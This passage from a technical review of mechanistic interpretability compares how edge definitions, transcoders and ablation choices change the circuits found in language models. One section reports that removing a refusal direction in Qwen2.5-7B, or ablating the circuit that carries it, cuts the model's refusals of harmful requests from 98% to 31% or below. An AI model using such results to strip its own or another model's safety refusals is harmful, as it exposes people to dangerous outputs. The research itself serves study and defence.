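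One of the experiment's authors agreed that a faithful replacement should behave similarly on new data, but thought that faithfulness requires more. For example, two networks could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match even though their circuits differ.

Another reader argued that a single layer could compute this Boolean function, so a faithful one-layer transcoder should be possible. The author replied that such a transcoder could be accurate on every input and still be unfaithful, because the real circuit has two steps and the transcoder is meant to reveal them.

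The author's stricter standard is the relevant one for someone interpreting edges, and it can be tested. When the input has $e = g = 1$, setting $e$ to 0 between the layers changes the original network's answer but not the cross-layer graph's prediction. This gives even a reader who cares only about predictions a reason to reject the graph, if those predictions include the effects of changing internal values.

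### A transcoder that memorises a data point

A transcoder can depart from the original mechanism without writing to several layers. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, used a one-layer network that computes the absolute value of each coordinate:

$$y_i = |x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each output depends on one input. On random data with many zeros, transcoders learned almost exactly these two features for each coordinate. Olah then made one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear repeatedly in the training data. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature that adds

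$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, the feature's activation is 1 on $p$, so it writes $(1, 1, 1, 0, \dots)$, which is the correct output. It stays silent when only one of the three coordinates is 1. The ordinary features for those coordinates shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$.

The original network does not treat $p$ specially. The new feature handles $p$ by itself, whereas the original mechanism needs three features, so fewer features are active. The new feature formed only when the data repeated a point and training penalised active features, and its strength depended on the product of the amount of repetition and the size of the penalty.

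If only the new feature is active near $p$, lowering the first coordinate from 1 to 0.9 changes the original network's first three outputs to (0.9, 1, 1) and the transcoder's to (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder therefore has edges from the first input to the second and third outputs that the original lacks. The reconstruction is perfect at $p$ itself, so the error term there is zero and doesn't reveal the extra edges.

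Olah argues that ordinary transcoders can diverge from a model only to a limited extent, because each one has a single nonlinear step and must match the model's true residual stream after that step. The Boolean experiment shows that matching every layer's output is a weaker safeguard when features can write across layers. Its cross-layer transcoder matched both layers' outputs on every input but still bypassed the link between them.

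### Comparing derivatives as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match the MLP's Jacobian as well as its output, by adding a penalty proportional to

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. For the first three coordinates at $p$, the true Jacobian is the identity matrix. The memorising feature in the example gives a matrix filled with ones. Six entries differ by 1, so the sum is 6 even though the output error is zero. Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive in a real model, but multiplying both by random vectors and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average.

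In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted. A layer-by-layer comparison would also detect the Boolean shortcut, because the real second layer responds to a small change in $e$ when the answer is true, but a transcoder with no active second-layer features has a derivative of zero there.

Matching derivatives also has limits. A transcoder can add barely active features with large weights, which changes its Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real model. If a feature is spread over ten neurons shared with other features, the Jacobian includes small responses from those features, which a good explanation of the active feature should leave out.

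Measurements on trained models suggest that the mismatch also occurs outside toy examples. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared Jacobians by cosine similarity, which is 0.58 for the two matrices above. In an 18-layer model, transcoders scored lower than a replacement built from sparsely active linear maps, and larger transcoders appeared to score lower than smaller ones. The rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed the number of active features. At $p$, only one feature is active, so the transcoder's matrix has rank 1, while the true matrix for the three coordinates has rank 3.

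In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared a transcoder with the MLP it replaced in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found a similarity of only about 0.3. Features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for nearly all of it, and the remaining features alone reached about 0.05. In two cross-layer transcoders, features that relied more on writing to later layers resembled neurons less. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation. But their measure covers only small changes to the input, and some of the mismatch could be the kind that Olah considers harmless.

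A language model with known units allows a more direct check. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons per MLP to be active at each token, so the MLP's output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained a transcoder with as many features as the layer had neurons and the same limit of eight active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between a true output vector and the closest learned one was 0.709. For an SAE trained on the MLP's output, the average was 0.465.

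A vector whose cosine with the true direction is 0.709 has only about half of its squared length along that direction. Korznikov and colleagues compared vectors and did not score edges, but inaccurate vectors can change the edge scores in an attribution graph.

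## How much circuits vary when the edge definition stays fixed

Researchers who compare two edge definitions on a trained language model usually ask how much the resulting graphs overlap. A low overlap is hard to interpret because two circuits can differ even when the definition stays the same. New prompts, another random seed or a different replacement value can each change which edges appear.

### Two circuits for one task

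In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for IOI circuits that share as few edges as possible. They trained an on–off mask that set inactive edges to zero, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 4.1%), while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the pairs overlapped by 5–11%, and every circuit was more than 91% accurate.

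Chen and colleagues explain this by pointing out that different subsets of edges can add up to nearly the same output. Suppose four edges each add 1 to the right name's lead, and the model needs a lead of 2. Any two of the edges are enough, so two working circuits can have no edges in common. A real model has far more edges and far more such subsets.

They also ran the search 20 times without the penalty. The circuits averaged 987 edges, but only 20 edges appeared in all of them. This is a strict test of agreement, since an edge with a 90% chance of being kept in each run has only a 12% chance of being kept in all 20. With the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every run, and a circuit of 11 common edges still chose the right name on over 90% of prompts.

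The smallest working circuit had three edges: from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the value input of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. It was right on 86.7% of prompts. In the original IOI work, head 10.7 was one of the heads that lower the correct name's logit. With no edge into the head's queries or keys, the circuit can't control where the head attends, so the head probably lowers the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once. That is enough to rank the names correctly without the S-inhibition heads, so a circuit that is accurate in isolation may not show how the intact model does the task.

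Stricter criteria leave less room for such alternatives. Chen and colleagues also tried Edge Pruning, another method that trains a mask. The least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the training objective was to pick the right name, and by 34% when the objective was to match the model's whole next-token distribution.

### Scores that change from prompt to prompt

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed exact patching scores for the edges of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. An edge's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A small shift in an edge's average score can change whether the edge appears in the circuit if the score is near the cutoff, but matters little otherwise.

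Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times and reran EAP-IG. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

Part of this variation comes from EAP-IG's formula, according to Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Instead of multiplying the sender's total change by an average gradient, their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each blend by the sender's change at that step:

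$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(z_u^{k+1} - z_u^{k}\big)^\top \nabla_v L^{k}.$$

Here $k$ numbers the blends from the original prompt ($k=0$) to the second prompt ($k=K$), $z_u^k$ is the sender's output at blend $k$, and $\nabla_v L^k$ is the gradient at the receiver's input at the same blend. The sum approximates conductance.

The two formulas give different results when the sender's output changes unevenly. For the same receiver capped at 1, a signal that falls from 2 to 0 causes a true change of −1. EAP-IG gives −1.8 if the signal is below the cap for 90% of the blends, and −0.2 if it is below the cap for only 10%. With enough steps, CEAP gives −1 in both cases. Wu and colleagues proved that if the output is a sum of separate functions of each signal, conductance ranks the signals in the same order as patching, while integrated gradients may not.

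The tests of CEAP covered four models and three tasks, with four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. CEAP circuits from different samples generally overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, with similar faithfulness.

Even with a better formula, wording still affects which circuit is found. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and hardly any across groups. Méloux and colleagues, by contrast, found an average overlap of 0.799 between circuits from paraphrased datasets, but they averaged scores over each dataset before selecting edges, which may hide differences between individual prompts.

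Faithfulness also varies between prompts, but some extreme values come from dividing by a small number. If the full model's measure changes by 0.01 between the two prompts and the circuit's by 0.05, the circuit's faithfulness is 500%, although the two changes differ by only 0.04. Wu and colleagues found that the worst scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's change was close to zero.

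### Different edges, same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges also behave differently. They used five Pythia models and a copying task. The model sees five random words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. For each model, they ran ACDC three times on each of five word sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which gave 75 circuits. They compared these with EAP-IG circuits of the same size.

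| Model | Jaccard index, ACDC runs on the same band | ACDC runs on different bands | ACDC and EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.28 |

Two ACDC runs on the same kind of data produced circuits with an overlap of only 0.385, so the overlap of 0.28 between ACDC and EAP-IG doesn't by itself show a sharp disagreement between the methods. They do differ in quality at this model size, since the ACDC circuits in Pythia-1.4B were 88% accurate and the EAP-IG circuits only 2%.

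The ACDC circuits were nearly interchangeable in use. On data from another run in the same band, a circuit kept 99.0–101.7% of its accuracy. Edges found in only one band helped on the other bands almost as much as on their own. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC found different routes through the same mechanism. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected different circuits with different functions in those models.

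Overlap alone can't distinguish these situations. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), two versions of an entity-binding task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.46, which is higher than for the interchangeable circuits in Pythia-1.4B. Yet one version's circuit was only 39% faithful on the other version, while that other version's own circuit was 93% faithful on it.

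Circuits can perform about equally well but have mostly different edges. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues found a 28-edge circuit for the greater-than task whose answers differed from the full model's on 19% of prompts. With other settings for combining and replacing activations, they found a 10-edge circuit whose answers differed on 20%. The two circuits shared three edges.

Tests that keep every outgoing edge of the circuit's senders can't detect such differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B with and without their senders' other edges. The common edges alone gave an accuracy of about 12%, and adding the others raised it by 85 percentage points. The score of the hand-found IOI circuit also depends on whether researchers ablate nodes or edges.

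### Changing only the replacement value

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) fine-tunes a model to perform a task through fewer and fewer edges. The removed edges carry activations from a second prompt. On the Python documentation task, the final circuits for Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B were 97–100% accurate.

Senthil Kumar also tested circuits for this task with mean activations on the removed edges. Accuracy was zero for a circuit in Gemma-3-1B and for another in Llama-3.2-3B, but 92% for one in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from models without fine-tuning were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of edges. Activations from a second prompt of the same form still carry information about the task's format, which averaging may blur. If a researcher tested one convention's circuit with a second prompt and another's with means, the convention tested with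 means could appear to have found useless edges.

The replacement value also affects which edges a search selects. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI several times, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. When the replacement values came from a second prompt, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every circuit. When the replacement values were zeros and the threshold was the same, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every circuit.

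### What a controlled comparison needs

Researchers can attribute a difference between two graphs to the edge convention only if both graphs use the same model, prompts, replacement value, output measure and nodes. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of nodes as the circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, then measured what share of each circuit's nodes recurred in at least half the prompts. Under EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% for heads and MLPs but 3.9% for individual MLP neurons. Someone who compared one convention on heads with another on neurons could mistake this gap for a difference in stability between the conventions.

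Coarse graphs may also overlap heavily for reasons that aren't specific to the task. Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLPs for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, much higher than the 0.23 between EAP-IG and relevance patching on the same task. Circuits found under two conventions could therefore overlap heavily because both include MLPs that the model uses for almost every task.

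When two circuits differ in size, their Jaccard index is limited even if the larger contains the smaller. A 10-edge circuit inside a 28-edge circuit has a Jaccard index of only 0.36, even though all ten edges match. In Senthil Kumar's IOI circuits from different random seeds, the typical Jaccard index was 0.53, but 93% of the smaller circuit's edges also appeared in the larger one. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the same number of edges under each convention, or by reporting both the Jaccard index and the share of the smaller circuit's edges found in the larger one.

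Even when circuits are the same size, their overlap needs to be compared with a random baseline. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) studied transformers trained to choose steps in formal proofs. When they repeatedly extracted groups of edges from one model, the groups had a Jaccard index of 0.78–0.80. In a model with 75% of its weights set to zero, random selections of the same size reached 0.75–0.77. Between that model and one without this constraint, the top ten attention heads had an overlap of 0.666. However, many heads had tied scores, and the code had picked among them in numerical order. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028.

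*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how much circuits overlap in language models that grade text. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–80%, circuits for different grading tasks by 24–49%, and random sets of edges by 0.7–5%. In one test, rewording the instructions left an overlap of 74.9%, so it changed the circuit no more than switching to the other half of the data did. By the same comparison, a 75% overlap between circuits built with two edge definitions would be no sign that the definitions differ. An overlap of 40% would show that they select different edges, but the researcher would still have to test whether the two graphs lead to different predictions about the model.

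Graphs of learned features need their own baseline for how much edges vary between runs. *CircuitSteer* (2026) reports two runs on Gemma-2-2B with different samples of examples. The two sets of edges had a Jaccard index of 0.765 for toxic text and 0.579 for sycophancy, while steering the model with the circuits' features had nearly the same effect in both runs.

Comparing edge scores directly, before applying any cutoff, removes some of this uncertainty. For a single pair of prompts, exact edge patching gives the same score every time, so sampling error can't explain a difference between two conventions. Repeating the comparison for many pairs shows how often the conventions disagree about an edge, which the overlap between two averaged graphs cannot show.

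## Comparisons on circuits of attention heads and MLPs

Published comparisons of head and MLP circuits rarely change only the edge convention, and the studies that first drew these circuits differ in several ways. Miller and colleagues sorted seven of these studies by six choices the researchers made. The table combines two of those choices: whether the researchers removed or restored the original signal, and whether they did so inside or outside the circuit.

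| Behaviour or method | Units | What the researchers changed | Replacement value | Token positions | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Nodes | From the original prompt | All | Restore the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Nodes | From the original prompt | Specific | Restore the circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Paths to find it, nodes to score it | Mean | Specific | Ablate the rest |
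| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edges | From a second prompt | All | Ablate the rest |
| Python documentation | Heads | Nodes | From the original prompt | Specific to find it, all to score it | Restore the circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Paths | From a second prompt | All | Ablate the rest |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Paths | From a second prompt | Specific | Ablate the rest |

No two rows match. ACDC and the greater-than work come closest to a controlled comparison, since they differ only in their output measures and in whether they patch single edges or longer paths. Their results also agree well, since every edge ACDC kept was in the greater-than circuit found by hand. Both graphs give MLPs their own nodes, which removes one large source of disagreement.

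### One circuit under several tests

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by patching paths, so they defined it as a list of edges at particular token positions. They scored it by ablating nodes, however, and it recovered 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with one choice changed at a time:

- Ablating the edges outside the circuit instead of the nodes raised the score substantially. At the specified token positions, the median was well over 100%.
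- Replacement values from single prompts gave lower scores than means did. The drop was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Ignoring the token positions in the circuit's definition consistently lowered the score.
- Computing the means from more prompts steadily raised the score.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than dividing one average by the other, as Wang and colleagues did.

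Edge ablation at the specified positions is the most direct test of the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. The node test keeps every edge between two circuit heads, while the edge test keeps only the listed ones. If both tests use the same replacement values and positions, they differ only in the unlisted edges, so those edges must lower the logit difference on balance.

Unlisted edges had the opposite effect in the Pythia copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues, where keeping them raised accuracy by 22 percentage points even in the smallest model. Switching from edges to nodes can therefore raise or lower a score.

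Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, described one way ablation can make a circuit outperform its model. They added "Mary was happy" to the middle of an IOI prompt, so that both names occur twice. The model's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's only fell from 3.12 to 2.72, for a faithfulness of 129%. With a third "Mary", faithfulness was 259%.

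In the published circuit, the duplicate-detecting heads receive input only from the second mention of the subject, John, so ablating everything else removes the repeated "Mary" from their input. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names, but in the circuit it attends mainly to John and so steers the name movers to the right answer. Restoring ten edges from the second "Mary" brought faithfulness down to 77%. The effect doesn't occur on ordinary IOI prompts, so it can't explain the scores that Miller and colleagues found. It does show that the ablation used in a test can itself push the model toward the right answer by removing a competing signal.

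Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model without MLPs. Its discoverers had scored it by patching nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit scored much higher with mean values than with values from a second prompt. Token positions also mattered, but unlike in IOI, the circuit scored low when its edges were kept only at the specified positions, which suggests that it does important work at positions outside its definition.

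The other circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Ablating with activations from a second prompt instead gave 0% accuracy for both the fully ablated model and the circuit. The second prompt always names an athlete from a different sport, so its activations add evidence for a wrong answer. The circuit's discoverers only wanted to locate factual recall, so this result doesn't refute them.

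In all three cases, Miller and colleagues tested a fixed list of edges. Their results show that the same list can pass one test and fail another, but they do not show that two edge conventions select different edges or support different mechanisms. To study how edges are selected, they compared node-based and edge-based searches, but only on the two compiled Tracr models. There, the edge-based searches had the advantage that they could reject an unimportant edge between two important nodes.

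### Scoring whole routes

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, search for complete routes from the embeddings to the logits instead of single edges. For a route through nodes $a$, $b$ and $c$, their method (Isolating Path Effects) computes how a change passes from each node to the next:

$$\Delta_a = f_a(x'_a) - f_a(x_a), \quad \Delta_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta_a) - f_b(x_b), \quad \Delta_c = f_c(x_c + \Delta_b) - f_c(x_c).$$

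Here $x$ is a node's input on the original prompt and $x'_a$ is the first node's input on a second prompt. The method adds $\Delta_c$ to the final residual state and measures the effect on the output. Another version removes the route by setting $\Delta_a = -f_a(x_a)$.

Edge patching recomputes everything after the receiver, while IPE recomputes only the nodes on the route. In the earlier toy network, the edge from A to M scored −8. IPE would split this score into −2 for the route from M straight to the output and −6 for the route through B, as patching a treeified network does.

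IPE limits the number of routes it tests by working backwards from the logits and extending a partial route only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that no complete route has a larger effect than its final part, which can be false when effects cancel. If a head receives +5 along one route and −5 along another, its total contribution may be zero, and the search would drop both routes.

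On IOI, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the published circuit but only 47.6% of the edges. Brunello and colleagues attribute the gap to there being many more possible edges than nodes. Different definitions of an edge may also contribute, because a published edge between two heads includes any MLPs between them, while IPE treats each step through an MLP as a separate edge. The percentages don't penalise extra nodes or edges, so a low enough threshold makes the published heads easy to recover, because nearly every head then lies on some selected route. The version of IPE that removes routes and the version that uses a second prompt found partly different nodes, and together they found all the published ones.

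Brunello and colleagues also entered IPE in the MIB benchmark. Each cell below shows the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better), then the distance from the full model's behaviour (lower is better).

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
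| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |
| Information flow routes | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.60 |
| IPE, removing routes | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.53 |
| IPE, second prompt | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

MIB accepts only edge scores, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all selected routes that use it. In a linear network, summing the scores of all routes through an edge gives exactly that edge's edge-patching score. The near tie between edge patching and IPE on GPT-2 small is therefore unsurprising, and the comparison doesn't test whether whole routes explain the model better.

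The second-prompt version of IPE is much closer to edge patching than to the other version of IPE. The two versions use different replacement values and output measures, and these changes together raised the first score from 0.72 to 2.24. MIB's tests use second prompts, which favours methods that do the same. On Qwen-2.5, both versions of IPE scored only moderately better than random edges. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in the deeper model, which would be a problem with the search and not with scoring routes.

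IPE agrees with the published IOI graph on most of the heads and about half of the edges. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the recovered edges may not include those from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries.

### Splitting the search at one layer

Changing the search can alter a circuit considerably even when the rule for scoring an edge stays the same. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, looked for the edges that make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refuse harmful requests. A single direction in the residual stream strongly affects refusal, so they compared normal runs with runs where that direction was removed.

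A direct search ranks edges anywhere between the input and the output by their effect on refusal. Their two-stage search first finds edges that rebuild the refusal direction at layer 15, then finds edges that turn the layer-15 state into a refusal. Both searches use EAP-IG to score edges. At equal sizes, the two-stage graphs were more faithful:

| Total edges | Two-stage search | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
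| 2,699 | 70.5% | 54.9% |
| 8,199 | 84.5% | 73.6% |
| 8,699 | 84.9% | 74.4% |
| 10,699 | 85.6% | 71.1% |

The direct graphs in the table contain the highest-scoring edges, whether or not those edges form complete paths. When Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu required every edge to lie on a path from input to output, the first direct graph with comparable faithfulness (86.5%) had 21,605 edges.

The difference also appeared in the model's written responses. The full model refused 98% of 64 harmful requests, and removing the refusal direction lowered this to 31%. With only the 10,699 two-stage edges intact, the model refused 91%, compared with 52% for the direct graph of the same size. Ablating either graph reduced refusals to 6% or less, so both contain edges necessary for refusal. This is weak agreement, because many different sets of edges could pass this test.

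The comparison is mostly about the search, but the two-stage method also slightly changes the definition of an edge. It scores early edges by their effect on the refusal direction at layer 15 rather than on the final output. It also passes the whole layer-15 state from the first graph to the second, so early components can affect late ones only through that state.

A two-stage graph can have fewer edges than a direct graph even if the mechanism is no simpler. An early MLP that influences 20 late blocks needs 20 edges in a direct graph. In a two-stage graph, it needs one edge into the layer-15 state, and all early components share the edges from that state to the late blocks. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu themselves caution against comparing edge counts between graphs with different boundaries or targets.

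They also studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, where circuit size depended strongly on the contrast between runs. When the contrast changed only the model's position along a sycophancy direction, connected graphs of about 15,000 to 16,500 edges reproduced 77–101% of the difference. When the contrast came from natural pairs of instructions, a graph from the input to the direction needed 200,000 edges to reach 83%.

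### When later components erase earlier outputs

Elhage and colleagues had seen only hints that later components erase earlier outputs. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They tracked how much of an early head's output $b$ remained in each later residual state $a$ by computing

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

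This ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For head 0.2, it stayed near 1 through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 (counting from zero). Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the direction opposite to head 0.2's output and together removed about 91% of it.

To test whether these heads were responding to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues removed head 0.2's output from their value inputs and left the rest of the residual stream unchanged. The share of that output that survived layer 2 rose from 0.12 to 0.91. This zero ablation of edges shows that most of the erasure depends on the edges from head 0.2 to the later heads.

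Erasure makes direct logit attribution misleading. This method multiplies a head's output by the directions for particular output tokens, as if no later component could alter the result. It therefore scores a frozen direct edge to the output. Across 30 text samples, the direct contributions of head 0.2 and of the erasing heads correlated at −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's contribution on average.

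In one example, the model completes a sentence about the top or bottom of a cupboard with "bottom". Direct attribution credits head 0.2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". But the credit stays the same when the head's input comes from unrelated text, so the head's effect on the word choice doesn't depend on the sentence.

The score of this edge would depend heavily on the convention. A frozen direct path counts head 0.2's whole contribution, so the edge gets a large score. Patching from a second prompt counts only what changes between prompts, so the score would be close to zero. Ablating the edge with zeros would also give a large score. Ablating the whole node, however, would also remove the signal that the erasing heads respond to, and the two effects would largely cancel.

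An edge's score also depends on which intermediate nodes are frozen. Path patching, as in the IOI work, freezes the other heads but recomputes the MLPs. The erasing heads would therefore get edges of their own, and the direct edge would keep its score. If MLPs did the erasing instead, their response would count as part of the direct edge and lower its score.

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, but the architecture allows erasure elsewhere. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves by construction that a transformer layer can read a stored vector and write its negative. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found heavy cancellation in 18 trained models. Contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, the bottom two layers erased the direction of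 the input token. A signal written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output, compared with up to eight tenths for a signal written in the last third.

When contributions cancel this much, the number of edges in a graph can depend on how its definition treats signs. For a single MLP neuron, Oskin found that about a dozen upstream components supply 90% of the net input, but it takes many thousands to reach 90% of the total absolute input.

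The count is smaller partly because positive and negative contributions cancel. If positive contributions total 8 and negative ones total 7, the net is 1, and a single contribution of 0.9 supplies 90% of it. A separate experiment gives better evidence that a few components can be enough for a prediction. Oskin kept a total of eight neurons and attention channels at a position, set the others there to zero, and still got the same token. Keeping eight random components instead never produced that token in 115 attempts.

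The units of the score also affected whether edges were visible. Oskin first described what a mid-layer component writes in terms of the output vocabulary, and what its receiver reads in terms of the receiver's own layer. The correlation between the two descriptions was −0.02, which suggested no link between the components. When Oskin described both in the receiver's terms, the correlation was 0.28.

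A signal can also remain in the residual stream when no later component depends on it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a test on small transformers trained to sort lists, which removes the first attention layer's output from the stream as soon as the first MLP has read it. This cuts every later edge from the attention layer but keeps its influence through the MLP. The signal was usually redundant by then, but in some models the second attention layer still used it.

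### Heads that recur and edges that don't

Circuits for the same or similar tasks tend to share more heads than edges:

| IOI circuits compared | Nodes in common | Edges in common |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, share recovered by IPE | 97.5% | 47.6% |
| Published circuit and the one for prompts with both names repeated | 100% | 92% |
| Published circuit and the one for prompts with a third "Mary" | 100% | 85% |
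| Two circuits trained to share few edges (Jaccard index) | 64.2% | 4.1% |

The second and third rows come from Nainani and colleagues, who used path patching throughout, so these rows show the effect of changing the prompts, not the edge convention. The larger circuits kept all 26 heads and the original 110 edges, and added 10 or 20 edges from the repeated "Mary". The last row comes from Chen and colleagues, and its node overlap is less impressive than it looks because the two circuits contained 68% and 73% of all nodes. Random sets of those sizes would have a Jaccard index of about 54%.

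Very different methods find induction heads and previous-token heads, which attend to the token before the current one. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' ACDC circuits, edges between these two kinds of head were almost always shared by all the word sets. Edges found for only one word set more often involved heads that spread their attention over many tokens or attend to the first token, and only 1–2% of those edges reappeared in all three runs.

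*Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) builds a graph from the attention patterns of a single run, without patching anything. On induction prompts in GPT-2 small, the graph almost always included heads 4.11, 5.5 and 5.8, which are also previous-token and induction heads in the IOI circuit. It included named heads from later layers only sometimes. Ablating the heads in the graph usually did more damage than ablating random sets of heads.

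*S^3martCirc* (2026) reports that methods that train a mask recovered a much smaller share of the published IOI nodes than its own method did, even when their circuits could have up to 200 nodes. A head's role can also depend on the intervention. In the same paper, heads 8.11 and 10.10 can act as intermediate steps under one intervention and move letters to the output under another.

The heads that lower the right name's logit are the least consistent part of the IOI account. ACDC missed them when it used the logit difference, and Brunello and colleagues left them out of their reference circuit. Merullo and colleagues found a corresponding head, 19.1, in GPT-2 Medium. The heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names and lower their logits, but head 19.1 attends only to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. This helps the model, and path patching ranked 19.1 as the most important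 head for the logit difference.

The rest of the IOI mechanism recurred in GPT-2 Medium, including the link from the inhibition heads to the name movers' queries. Merullo and colleagues used the same path patching as the original work, so their result shows that the account holds in another model but leaves open whether it holds under another edge definition.

Merullo and colleagues also tested the account by intervening on the model in a task where it names the colour of an object. In this task, 25 of the 32 most important heads were the same as in IOI, but the inhibition heads sent an unhelpful signal. When the researchers made four middle-layer heads act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This result is evidence for the link between the inhibition heads and the name movers, in addition to the patching scores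 first used to identify it.

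## Comparisons on graphs of learned features

Two graphs of attention heads can have the same nodes, because the heads are part of the model. Learned features come from an extra network, so switching to another transcoder changes the nodes as well as the edges. Published comparisons of feature graphs therefore rarely match edges one to one. They mostly test whether two graphs support the same account of the mechanism, or whether an edge score predicts the effect of an intervention.

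### Two explanations of one licence text

The MIT licence, a widely used software licence, lets users "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" in this phrase with nearly 100% probability. The researchers who built the Boolean network, in which a cross-layer transcoder skipped a real step, drew attribution graphs for this prediction with both kinds of transcoder.

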